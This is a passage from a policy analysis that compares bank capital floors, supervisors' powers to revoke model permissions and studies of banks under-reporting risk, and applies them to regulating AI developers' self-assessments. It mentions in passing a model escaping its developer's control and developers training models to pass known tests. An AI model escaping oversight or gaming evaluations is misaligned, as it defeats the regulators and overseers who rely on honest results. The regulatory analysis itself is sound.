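A fallback starts only after someone finds a fault in a self-assessment. A floor limits the damage before then by restricting how far even the most reassuring findings can reduce a firm's obligations. Bank regulators set floors on the outputs of banks' internal models and on some of the inputs.

### The Basel output floor

Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank with internal models calculates its risk-weighted assets twice. The modelled total, M, uses the bank's approved models, plus the regulator's formulas for anything the bank doesn't model. The standardised total, S, uses the formulas throughout. The bank's capital requirement then depends on:

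the larger of M and 0.725 × S

If S is 100 and M is 60, the bank must use 72.5. If M is 80, it uses 80. Models can therefore reduce the total by at most 27.5%, and once a bank is at the floor, a lower estimate doesn't reduce the total further.

The Committee wanted to reduce excessive variation in banks' figures and make their capital ratios easier to compare. The 72.5% level was a political compromise. Disagreement over it delayed the final Basel III agreement by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*.

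Because the floor applies to the total, it can fail to limit the effect of a single bad model. In the Committee's own example, a bank has a standardised total of 140 and a modelled total of 76, so the floor raises its figure to 101.5. One group of its loans accounts for 32 under the standardised approach but only 5 under the model. If the bank modelled only that group, its total would be 113. That is above 101.5, so the floor would have no effect, and the bank would keep the whole saving of 27 even if the estimate of 5 were far too low.

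### Floors on inputs

An input floor sets a minimum for one of the numbers that go into a model. For example, trading desks' default-risk models must use a default probability of at least 0.03%, even if the rest of the model is very cautious.

Another example is the share of a loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), which contains the UK's final rules, sets a minimum of 30% for the unsecured part of a partly secured retail loan. A bank that expects to lose 20% of that part has to assume 30%. Required capital is proportional to this share, so the requirement for that part of the loan rises by half.

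An input floor can catch a bad estimate that the output floor missed, but only if the error takes that input below its minimum. A 0.03% minimum would not have caught the averaging error that ECB inspectors found, which gave a default rate of 2.7% instead of 3.1%.

For some assets, regulators don't accept a bank's model at all. New Zealand requires the standardised approach for lending to governments and other banks. The UK is withdrawing banks' permission to use their own estimates for property that earns rent or other income.

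### New Zealand's stricter version

New Zealand limits the effect of banks' internal models more tightly than the Basel standard does. Under the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Capital Review Decisions 2019* (2019), the four banks with internal models can't go below 85% of the standardised figure for credit risk. They must also multiply their modelled figure by 1.2, up from 1.06. The central bank expected the two measures to bring modelled figures to about 90% of standardised ones.

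Suppose the standardised figure is 100. A bank whose model gives 75 multiplies it by 1.2 and uses 90, which is above the floor of 85. If the model gives 60, the multiplier raises it only to 72, so the bank uses 85 instead. The floor affects only banks whose models give less than about 71.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *2025 Capital Review Summary of Submissions and Policy Decisions* records a dispute over these settings. The large banks wanted Australia's floor of 72.5% and multiplier of 1.1. Mid-sized banks, which use the standardised approach, generally wanted a floor of 100%, which would have removed the large banks' advantage. The central bank kept both settings, partly on the grounds that New Zealand's banks and their supervisor have fewer resources to build and scrutinise models than those in other countries. In its *Submission*, the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, objected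 that the 85% floor makes the country an international outlier.

The review also noted a weakness in any floor defined as a percentage. If a regulator makes the standardised approach less demanding, the floor falls too. One argument against lowering the 85% floor was that planned changes to the standardised approach would already cut the large banks' required capital by about 6%.

### A floor in exchange for quicker approval

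The ECB has started replacing some of its advance checks on models with a floor. Banks previously had to wait for its review before making a material change to a credit-risk model, and maintain the old and new versions in the meantime. Since 1 October 2026, a bank can normally introduce the change shortly after submitting a complete application, according to the ECB (2026). The bank's internal control staff must first credibly confirm that the new model meets the rules.

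In return, the bank gets almost none of the capital saving until the ECB has inspected the model on site. Until then, the new risk weights can't fall below 98% of the current ones. If the old model gives 100 and the new one gives 80, the bank must use 98. When a bank extends a model to more loans, the floor is 100% of the current risk weights, so there is no saving. The ECB can still insist on a full review first in sensitive cases.

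This frees inspectors for models that look riskier. In 2025, the ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of models, more than 90% of them because a bank had asked for an approval or a change. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026), the EU's banking authority also found that the number of changes classed as material had strained supervisors, and it has narrowed the definition.

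The ECB's floor uses the bank's existing risk weights as its reference, whereas the output floor uses the regulator's formula. The ECB's approach works if the existing model is sound, and the ECB says its earlier review of models has given it more confidence in them. A regulator copying the approach would need to keep the reference at the last figure it had inspected. If it allowed a further 2% reduction after every change, ten changes could reduce the figure by about 18% without an inspection.

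### Where the output floor applies

The Basel timetable started the floor at 50% in 2023 and raises it to 72.5% in 2028, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2020) set out. Countries have followed their own schedules:

- **EU.** The 72.5% floor is in the banking law that the EU published in June 2024, according to ISLA's *Basel III*. It applies mainly to a banking group as a whole, EY's *Output floor* explains, so a single subsidiary can be below 72.5% if the group is not.
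- **UK.** The final rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?* describes a transition to the full 72.5% that lasts until 2030.
- **US.** The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), proposed in March with two other agencies, would end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk, leaving nothing there for a floor to limit. It would keep models for trading risk but without an output floor, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, as reported by Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*.

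### Does a binding floor discourage good models?

Once a bank is at the floor, its capital requirement no longer depends on its model's risk estimates. If the bank makes a new loan with a standardised figure of 100 and stays at the floor, the loan adds 72.5 to its total whether the model's figure is 20 or 90. The bank therefore has less reason to prefer safer loans, or to pay people to identify them.

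One model can also eliminate the saving from another, which is the complaint in *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*. Suppose a bank's standardised figures are 80 for loans and 20 for trading, and its models would give 50 and 10. If the bank modelled only trading, it would save 10. But if it already models its loans, its total is 50 + 20 = 70, which the floor raises to 72.5. Adding the trading model lowers the modelled total to 60, but the bank still has to use 72.5, so the trading model saves nothing, however good it is.

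*Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports the Basel Committee's projection that the floor will determine the capital requirement for almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021. But there is little evidence that floors make banks abandon models. *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB* mentions one globally important bank that planned to give up trading models altogether, but it also cites the models' cost, which is one of several reasons besides the floor that few banks want permission to use them for their trading desks.

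New Zealand's experience suggests that banks can keep using models under a strict floor. All four large banks still have permission to do so, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Capital requirements for banks in New Zealand*, even though the expected saving is only about 10%. The central bank argues that this is enough incentive. However, the four banks can draw on their Australian parents' expertise, so modelling may cost them less than it would cost an independent bank.

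Regulators can also combine the floor with a higher multiplier, as the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's paper on how to set the floor, *Capital Review* (2022), recommended. The multiplier raises every bank's requirement but still requires more capital for a riskier loan, and the floor is a backstop for banks with unusually low figures. This seems to answer the objection well, provided most banks stay above the floor.

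### Why AI obligations need a different kind of floor

A regulator can calculate 72.5% of a capital requirement because all of it is measured in money. A developer's default obligations for cyberattack risk might include filters, identity checks, outside testing and isolated environments for agents, which share no unit that would let a regulator calculate a percentage of them.

If the regulator limited departures by counting obligations, a developer could drop the most useful ones and keep the rest. Weighting obligations by cost would give little credit to a cheap safeguard that works well. The natural unit is how much each obligation reduces risk, but nobody can measure that for a catastrophe, and the regulator would probably have to rely on an estimate from the developer whose optimism it wanted to limit.

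Percentage limits work for a few individual duties. A regulator could say that no finding may shorten a 60-day wait to less than 44 days. But 44 days may be more than enough for one test and too short for another that takes 50 days.

Three other limits don't need a common unit. They are design suggestions reasoned from the banking rules:

- **Safeguards no assessment can waive.** The regulator lists a few that always apply.
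- **One tier below the default.** The regulator groups safeguards into tiers, and a self-assessment can lower the developer's obligations by only one.
- **A cap on each assessment.** A single piece of evidence can reduce obligations only so far until different evidence supports it.

### One bad test under each limit

Suppose a regulator requires six safeguards by default in each of three risk domains. For biological weapons, the safeguards are incident reporting, secure storage of the model's weights, a filter on dangerous requests, human review of suspicious accounts, identity checks for sensitive work and an outside test before release. A middle tier requires only the first four, and a light tier requires only incident reporting. The other two domains have similar tiers.

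In this example, a developer tests how long its model can work without supervision. The testers stop too early, so the model looks much less capable than it is. The developer uses this result in its findings on cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, and each finding would justify the light tier. The table shows how many safeguards remain in each domain. For the cap, it assumes that one test can relax the obligations in only one domain, and that the developer chooses the biological weapons domain.

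| Limit | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three safeguards no assessment can waive | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One tier below the default | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One domain per test | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| All three limits together | 6 | 4 | 6 |

If there is no limit on how far a self-assessment may depart from the default obligations, someone who asks the model for help with a pathogen will probably get it, and the developer's only remaining duty will be to report the incident if it finds out.

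If no assessment can waive incident reporting, secure storage or the filter, the filter still refuses most such requests. This rule works much like an input floor because it applies in every domain, regardless of the rest of the assessment. The best safeguards to make mandatory are those that add little burden when a model is harmless and prevent irreversible mistakes. Secure storage is a good example, since a developer can't get stolen weights back. The list would need regular updates, though, and if it grew too long, permission to depart from the default obligations would be worth very little.

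The one-tier limit also keeps human review, which might catch someone who gets past the filter. The regulator would have to measure the tier from the default obligations, not from the developer's current tier, or two optimistic assessments in a row could bring the developer down to the light tier. If the regulator sets the default too low, the limit still lets a developer go one tier lower, which is the same weakness that New Zealand's review revealed.

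A cap on each assessment is the only one of the three limits that deals directly with a shared error. It keeps all six safeguards for cyberattack and loss of control, because one faulty test can't relax them too. But it leaves almost no protection against biological weapons, even though more safeguards remain in total than under either of the other limits. The regulator would also have to check that new evidence was different in kind, or the developer could run the same kind of test three times and count it as three assessments.

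A cap could follow the ECB's rule more closely and limit how many people get the lighter safeguards before an outside check. A developer with 10 million users might remove identity checks for 200,000 of them, or 2%. This could work for common, minor misuse, but it would be a poor limit for biological weapons, where one user may be enough to cause serious harm. It would also do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

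In this example, the three limits work best together, since each covers a gap in the others. They could make something like the ECB's exchange possible for AI. An office with few specialists could let a developer apply a new finding immediately, allow it to drop one tier in one domain, and consider further relief after outside evaluators had checked the evidence. This would suit hosted models but not open weights, since a developer can restore safeguards only on models it hosts.

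Strict limits could discourage developers from investing in risk assessment, just as a binding floor discourages banks from investing in their models. Suppose the light tier would save a developer $10 million and the middle tier $4 million, and the evidence for either costs $5 million. Under the one-tier limit, the developer would spend $5 million to save $4 million, so it would do better to accept the default obligations. A bank in that position can stop modelling, while a developer that follows the EU Code still has to assess its models but would have little reason to spend the $5 million on doing it well. Letting the developer drop a second tier once outside evaluators had confirmed its finding would restore some of that incentive.

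## What process is a developer owed before permission is withdrawn?

A developer about to lose a permission will want to see and answer the evidence against its assessment, and perhaps to fix the fault first. These rights help prevent a regulator from acting arbitrarily or for political reasons, but too many of them would keep a discredited assessment in force while the dispute continues. Existing laws range from giving the firm a deadline for fixing the fault to letting the regulator act without warning.

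### Repairs, a warning or neither

Under Article 101 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, *Ongoing review of the permission to use internal approaches*, a bank that no longer meets the requirements for its internal model must either satisfy its supervisor that the effect is immaterial or present a plan to restore compliance. The supervisor sets a deadline and must demand a better plan if the one presented is unlikely to achieve full compliance. If the bank probably can't comply in time and hasn't shown that the effect is immaterial, the supervisor must revoke the permission or limit it to the areas that comply or could soon do so.

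A bank can therefore keep using a faulty model while it carries out the plan. But if the model misses important risks, the supervisor must get the fault corrected or reduce its consequences, for example with a capital add-on. Under its own rules, New Zealand's central bank similarly gave Westpac 18 months for repairs and raised the bank's minimum capital.

Before a US federal agency begins proceedings to withdraw or even suspend a licence, it must normally give the licensee written notice of the facts that may justify action, then a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Imposition of sanctions; determination of applications for licenses*, 2017) sets this requirement, but lets the agency skip both steps if the conduct was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a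 nearly identical rule that also covers changes to a licence.

Aviation law gives the firm much less process. Section 44702(d) of the United States Code's *Issuance of certificates* lets the FAA delegate inspections and the issuing of certificates to private people. The FAA can rescind that delegation "at any time for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate".

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this literally in *Geoffrey Orlandi v. Billy Nolen* (2024). Orlandi tested would-be pilots on the FAA's behalf and charged non-refundable fees before checking whether they were eligible. One applicant paid about $800 and then learned that he hadn't logged enough flying experience. The FAA ended Orlandi's authority. The court held that it had no power to review whether the FAA's reasons were good, only whether the FAA had fallen well short of its own procedures in a way that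 harmed him. Orlandi also argued that his supervisors should have warned him earlier. The court replied that if the FAA first had to let the holder of a delegation correct the misconduct, it couldn't rescind the delegation "at any time".

Suppose an AI regulator finds that a developer's biological tests miss dangerous abilities, and that the mistake was honest. The outcome depends on which law the regulator's powers resemble:

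| Legal model | What happens at first | How the developer can keep its permission | What a court could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 101 | Permission continues, with extra safeguards if the fault is material | Show that the effect is immaterial, or repair the tests by a deadline | The reasons, and whether the response was proportionate |
| Section 558(c) | Permission continues, unless public safety requires otherwise | Show that the tests comply, or correct them | The reasons, and whether the regulator gave proper notice |
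| Section 44702(d) | Permission can end at once | It has no right to keep it | Whether the regulator followed its own procedures |

### Right, licence or delegated function

If the permission is a right, a developer that meets the conditions keeps it, and the regulator has to justify withdrawing it. Article 101 comes fairly close to this, although the bank has to prove that a breach is immaterial. A US court might also treat such a permission as a kind of property, which the government can't take without some form of hearing.

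If a federal permission to self-assess is a licence, section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act normally entitles the developer to a warning and a chance to comply before the permission is withdrawn, but the regulator can act first in an emergency. The Act defines licences broadly, so the permission would probably count as one unless Congress provided otherwise. Section 558(c) wouldn't bind a state regulator such as California's.

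If the permission is a delegated function, the regulator has delegated part of its job to the developer and can take it back. This view has some merit, because when a developer's finding lifts a default obligation, the developer has answered a question that the regulator would otherwise have answered, as Boeing did when it certified its own aircraft.

But a regulator with the FAA's power could withdraw a permission because the developer had criticised the government, and the developer would struggle to get a court to review the reason. In its notice to Orlandi, the FAA cited his fees and also complained that he had been "argumentative and unreceptive" on the phone. A regulator will probably also see a developer that disputes its test results as argumentative.

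A licence with a safety exception that the regulator can use in practice seems the best fit. The process can be fairly light if withdrawal only returns the developer to the default obligations, but it should be more demanding if withdrawal forces a halt.

Section 44702(d) still has two features worth copying. Anyone affected by a delegate's action can ask the FAA to reconsider it, whereas the provisions of the other two laws described here protect only the firm. An AI regulator could let outsiders challenge a developer's finding. Since December 2020, the FAA has also had to review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature of an airliner before delegating certain safety findings, unless the task is routine. An AI regulator that checked a developer's assumptions before granting permission would probably have fewer permissions to withdraw later.

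### How the ECB hears banks

The *SSM Regulation*, which sets out the ECB's supervisory powers, gives the largest banks in the euro area a right to a hearing. Before the ECB decides, it must let the bank comment, and it can rely only on objections the bank has been able to answer. If it must act urgently to prevent significant damage to the financial system, it can make a provisional decision and hear the bank as soon as possible afterwards.

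The bank then has a month to request a review by a board of five experts from outside the ECB, who must give an opinion within two months. The ECB has to take the opinion into account but can reject it. The decision applies in the meantime unless the ECB suspends it.

The ECB's *Administrative Board of Review* reports that the board completed 36 opinions in its first ten years. The board found seven requests inadmissible. In 12 of the other 29 cases, it recommended that the ECB drop its decision, change it or explain it better. That is often enough to suggest that the review is more than a formality, though a better explanation may not have helped the bank much.

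Some of the requests in 2019 and 2020 concerned internal models, but the opinions are confidential. The board completed only seven opinions in total in those two years, so banks seem to have challenged very few of the 253 decisions that followed the ECB's review of models this way. None of the ten court disputes on the ECB's list is about an internal model, and there appears to be no EU court ruling on withdrawing permission to use one.

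The nearest rulings concern other supervisory decisions. In the Sberbank cases, the ECB charged a penalty for breaches of limits on large loans, assuming that national law made the penalty automatic. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the decision because the ECB hadn't considered the circumstances. Automatic triggers for AI permissions could face the same objection, so the law would need to state clearly where the regulator has no discretion. By contrast, the EU's top court accepted some of the ECB's capital deductions as proportionate, according to MLex's *Deutsche Bank, Bausparkasse lose EU appeal over ECB treatment of payment commitments* (2026).

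Acting informally doesn't always protect a regulator from review. In October 2024, ECB supervisors emailed Santander their view that the bank had to deduct certain Brazilian tax assets from its capital. The ECB argued that the email was just part of an informal dialogue. Huertas, in *When does an informal ECB communication become a challengeable act*, explains that the General Court disagreed, because the email fixed what Santander had to do and made a later penalty more likely. By the same reasoning, if an AI regulator emailed a developer to say it no longer accepted the developer's cyberattack findings, that email might already be a decision the developer could challenge.

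A firm can lose its permission even after fixing the fault. Agence Europe's *EU General Court confirms withdrawal of AAB Bank's authorisation* reports that the General Court upheld the withdrawal of an Austrian bank's licence for years of weak controls on money laundering, although the bank had since corrected the breaches. Article 101 is more lenient about faults in internal models, which seems reasonable for an honest error but not for concealment.

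### What the AI Act gives developers

Before fining a developer under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the developer at least 21 days to respond to the findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see the documents the Commission relies on, with confidential parts removed, and can object if the Commission appoints an evaluator who isn't independent. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

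The Commission can act much faster in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. The regulation sets no time limit on these measures and no deadline for a hearing afterwards. For orders other than fines, Article 94 of the Act applies the safeguards of EU product-safety law, which normally give a firm at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

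### When the hearing outlasts the model

The 21-day minimum for a reply is the same as the time between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If a developer released a model every three weeks and the regulator had to spend two months on a hearing before acting, the developer could release two more models relying on the discredited tests.

Courts are even slower. Santander waited 17 months after the email to learn that it could bring its case, and the court still had to decide whether the ECB was right. The ECB put the Italian bank Carige under temporary administration in 2019, and the dispute was going back to a lower court in July 2025, according to MLex's *ECB's annulled Banca Carige administration decision heads back to lower EU court* (2025). Even a request for interim relief can take months. In the General Court's *PNB Banka v ECB*, a bank that had lost its licence asked for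 such relief in November 2020, and the court took 12 weeks to refuse it for lack of urgency.

For these reasons, an AI regulator should probably be able to suspend a permission first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. EU law already works partly this way. *Case 4/2024* (2024), a ruling by the SRB Appeal Panel, which hears appeals against the EU's authority for failing banks, explains that a decision stays in force during a court challenge unless a judge suspends it.

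The hearing is still worth holding after the model is obsolete. If the permission covers a risk domain, its outcome determines how the regulator treats the developer's next model.

The regulator may also be wrong. When the ECB used its own model to check whether banks had set aside enough money for risky loans, it first estimated a shortfall of €13 billion. After the banks objected, it cut its demands to about €7 billion and later reduced them again, according to Bloomberg Law's *ECB Curbs Black Box Models to End Standoff Over Risky Loans* (2025). The banks may have corrected a poor estimate or just lobbied well, but a developer should likewise be able to contest a regulator's test.

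A suspension can also do harm before anyone reviews it, for example if an official times it to spoil a competitor's launch. To limit this risk, the regulator could give written reasons on the day it suspends the permission, restrict the suspension to the affected domain, and send its evidence to an independent panel within ten days. The panel would then have 30 days to rule. If the regulator missed its deadline, the permission would return, but a developer that delayed the hearing would stay under the default obligations.

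If the panel confirmed the fault, the developer could still have a period to repair it, like the one in Article 101. But extra capital can't cover a developer's error in the meantime, so the developer should make the repairs under the default obligations.

### Permissions that expire

A permission could instead end automatically after a year unless the regulator renewed it. The developer would have to submit new evidence to keep the permission, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove a fault to end it. The Capital Requirements Directive requires supervisors to review banks' permissions at least every three years, which would be far too slow for AI. With 20 to 40 permissions across the US industry, annual renewal would mean roughly two or three decisions a month.

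Section 558(c) is a problem for this approach because it keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force until the agency makes a final decision, if the holder applied for renewal on time. This protects firms from slow agencies, but it would also let a developer keep an outdated permission for as long as the regulator took to decide. Congress could instead let a pending application preserve the developer's obligations for existing models only, and apply the default obligations to new ones.

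Expiry could also make it easier to withdraw a permission for political reasons, since a hostile official would only have to wait for it to lapse. A regulator should therefore have to give reasons for refusing to renew a permission, just as it would for revoking one.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Published triggers make it harder to disguise a political decision as a safety decision, because the developer can point out that nothing on the list has happened. But no list will cover every danger, so the regulator also needs a general power to suspend a permission for safety reasons. Because that power is the easiest to abuse, it would make sense for the panel to review its use within days.

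The panel's members would need to understand model evaluations, and many people who do have worked for a developer. When the Commission assesses whether an AI evaluator is independent, it looks at contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A similar test could apply to panel members, although a strict one might leave very few candidates. The panel's rulings should probably bind the regulator, unlike the ECB board's opinions, because a court is unlikely to correct a mistake in time to matter.

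The evidence may include a whistleblower's name, a competitor's results or details that would help someone make a weapon. The AI Act's procedures offer a workable compromise by normally letting the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts see the Commission's documents without redactions, but not share them with the developer. If one of these advisers goes to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the adviser and the new employer must both tell the Commission.

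A regulator also has to protect its tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. The Commission can make a developer turn off logging that would record how evaluators use its model. But the developer's staff can't repair their assessment without seeing some of the failures. The regulator could show them half of its test questions and use the other half to check the repair.

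## Does the threat of revocation make assessments less optimistic?

A developer that could lose its permission may assess its models more carefully from the start, so revocation could be useful even if the regulator rarely uses it. How well the threat works depends on what the developer gains from an optimistic assessment and what it expects to happen if someone finds out. Economists have studied these incentives in banks since the 1990s, mostly by looking at capital penalties.

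### When optimism pays

Suppose a developer can choose between a cautious finding and an optimistic one that would lighten its obligations. The optimistic finding pays if:

G > d × a × L

G is the developer's gain from the lighter obligations, d is the chance that someone detects the optimism, a is the chance that the regulator then withdraws permission, and L is the value of the permission it withdraws.

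Losing one risk domain would cost the developer less than losing the whole permission, but the regulator is more likely to carry out the smaller threat. Suppose the chance of detection is 50% in both cases:

| What the regulator withdraws | Value lost (L) | Chance it acts (a) | a × L | Expected loss (d × a × L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole permission | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| One risk domain | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | 9 |

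An optimistic finding worth 7 pays if the regulator can withdraw only the whole permission, but not if it can withdraw the one domain.

The numbers are illustrative and depend on the regulator being six times as likely to withdraw reliance in one domain as to withdraw it entirely. New Zealand's central bank did revoke one of ANZ's permissions and never carried out its threat against Westpac, but two cases are too few to estimate a ratio.

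The result reverses if the regulator would withdraw the whole permission more than 18% of the time, if it would withdraw a single domain less than a third of the time, or if smaller units make optimism much harder to detect. For example, if the same inspectors had to cover more units and the chance of detection fell from 50% to 25%, the expected loss from the one-domain threat would be only 4.5.

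A developer could also use one optimistic test in three domains and gain 7 in each. If the regulator withdrew reliance in only one domain, the developer would gain 21 and expect to lose 9. Withdrawing it in all three would raise the expected loss to 27, but the regulator might hesitate again because it would be withdrawing nearly everything.

False alarms also weaken the threat, because developers have less reason to be honest if they may be punished anyway. If a cautious finding has a 20% chance of being wrongly contradicted, optimism raises the chance of contradiction by only 30 percentage points, from 20% to 50%. The added expected loss is 0.3 × 18, or 5.4, so the developer again gains by making the optimistic finding worth 7.

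Finally, the threat of revocation deters little if the permission is worth little. Strict floors reduce what a developer gains from an optimistic finding, but they also reduce what it would lose if the regulator revoked the permission. A longer exclusion increases that loss.

### Making a firm pay for its own forecast

Regulators can also penalise optimism with fines. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) analysed a Federal Reserve proposal that would have let banks choose their own capital requirements for trading. A bank would state the most it expected to lose over the next period and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would pay a fine proportional to the excess. For example, if the fine were twice the excess, a bank that committed to $10 million and lost $14 million would pay $8 million.

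A low commitment lets the bank hold less capital but makes a fine more likely, so the bank has a reason to give its real estimate. That estimate can include things its managers know but its model leaves out, and the regulator doesn't have to inspect the model.

Kupiec and O'Brien simulated 12 banks with different lending opportunities. Deposit insurance gives such banks a subsidy for taking risks, because shareholders keep the gains while the insurer repays depositors if the bank fails. With no capital rules, this subsidy was worth a total of 69 units. A fine rate of 1 reduced it to about 21, a rate of 2 to about 11, and a rate of 3 to about 10.

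Higher fines stopped helping because of the banks that were still gambling. These banks had few profitable loans, so they stood to gain most from a very risky bet. If the bet failed badly enough, the bank would be insolvent and the regulator couldn't collect the fine. Kupiec and O'Brien concluded that banks like these need more direct regulation. Dowd (2002) is harsher in *Assessing the Pre‐Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, finding that the approach works when banks have unlimited capital and can't fail, in which case it isn't needed.

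The threat of revocation likewise has little effect on a developer that is running out of money or believes its next release will decide whether it survives, because such a developer cares little about a permission it might use in two years. And if an optimistic assessment leads to a catastrophe, the developer will have much bigger problems than losing its permission. The threat therefore has to apply to earlier and smaller failures, such as an outside test that contradicts a finding.

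Kupiec and O'Brien also point out that a bank can avoid rules on one activity by moving equivalent risks into another. In their example, a bank that faces fines on its trades makes an equally risky loan instead. Reclassifying an AI incident to protect a permission would have a similar effect.

### Floors and audits

If a firm has too little to lose for fines and revocation to deter it, a regulator can require it to put more at risk. Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, shows that supervisors with a limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks may need a minimum capital requirement that doesn't depend on the risk banks report. Shareholders with more of their own money in the bank gain less from gambling with other people's, and a bank with more net worth can pay a larger penalty, since a penalty can't take more than the bank is worth.

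For AI, the safeguards that no assessment can waive would do only part of this. They would limit the gain from optimism, but a regulator can't collect money from a safeguard such as a filter on dangerous requests. To add a financial penalty, the regulator could require developers to post a bond that they would forfeit for concealment.

*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2019) focuses on detection. The bank chooses which risk model to show the supervisor, which Colliard calls a "hidden model" problem. The supervisor can discourage biased choices by auditing models, but audits are expensive, so it makes capital requirements respond less to reported risk than they ideally would. A bank then saves less by reporting a low figure, and the supervisor doesn't need to audit as much. Letting a developer drop only one tier of safeguards at a time would similarly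 reduce the gain from an optimistic assessment and the need for audits.

An earlier version, Colliard (2015), found that banks that report low risk and then suffer abnormal losses should pay a penalty, but that this method needs changes when the uncertainty is about very rare losses. It also called recent capital ratios that ignore risk counterproductive, which seems to conflict with Blum. They may disagree because Colliard assumes the supervisor can audit models, while Blum assumes it may struggle to catch or punish anyone. An AI regulator with a small staff and no agreed method for measuring catastrophic risk looks more like Blum's supervisor.

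### Are banks cautious or optimistic?

Early studies of real trading models found that banks overstated their risks. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) found that the value-at-risk figures of six large US banks were generally too high between 1998 and 2000. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined the six largest Canadian banks over 7,354 trading days. At 99% confidence, losses should have exceeded value-at-risk on about 74 of those days, but they did so on only two. Pérignon and colleagues estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%. They attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to banks underestimating how far gains in one business would offset losses in another.

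Later studies compared banks under different amounts of pressure and found the opposite. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected quarterly data on 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They tested whether a bank had more exceptions after its equity fell. A bank with less equity might take different risks, but if it reports them honestly, it should still have an exception on only one day in a hundred.

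When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 exceptions per quarter. The estimate compares each bank with its own record and allows for market shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, it implies that a bank with that much less equity understated its value-at-risk by about 20%. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers failed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

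Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and amber backtesting zones. A bank in the green zone has a strong reason to avoid the extra scrutiny that comes with amber, while a bank that expects to be in amber anyway has less to lose from another exception. Banks just above the boundary averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks below it. Allowing for differences between banks and quarters reduces the gap to roughly one exception.

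This is suggestive, but only 24 observations were in the amber group. Exceptions also cluster, so a bank that has just had several is likely to have more regardless of its incentives. Begley and colleagues address the clustering in other tests by controlling for earlier exceptions, and they argue that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change suddenly at the boundary. If they are right, a penalty deters a firm less once it expects to incur the penalty anyway.

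#### Different estimates for the same borrower

Loans allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often lend to the same company and each has to estimate the chance that the company will default.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared banks that shared the same large loans and found that those with less capital reported lower risk. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. In that version, low-capital and high-capital banks' estimates of the chance of default could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33%.

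The pattern held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and it was stronger for private companies, where outsiders have less information to check an estimate against. This suggests that banks with less capital weren't just more relaxed about risk. Their estimates also explained loan interest rates less well, so they seem to have left out some of what they knew.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies Germany's gradual introduction of internal models from 2007. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so the same company could have a loan from one bank whose capital charge depended on that bank's estimate of default risk, and a loan from another bank whose charge did not. Estimates for the same company in the same year were 22–29% lower when they determined the capital charge, but losses on those loans were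 similar or higher. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the modelled loans.

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in banks' existing estimates when a portfolio moved to the new system. The worst underestimates were for loans that banks made after the reform, so a supervisor watching for sudden revisions would have missed the problem. Underestimation was also greater at banks that were short of capital and under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

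Banks' risk estimates sometimes differ for reasons unrelated to incentives. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compares nine large US banks' estimates for shared loans. The estimates varied a lot, but only a few banks gave systematically higher or lower estimates than the rest. Likewise, if two AI developers disagree about the risk of the same model, a regulator should not assume that the lower estimate is dishonest.

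#### How both can be true

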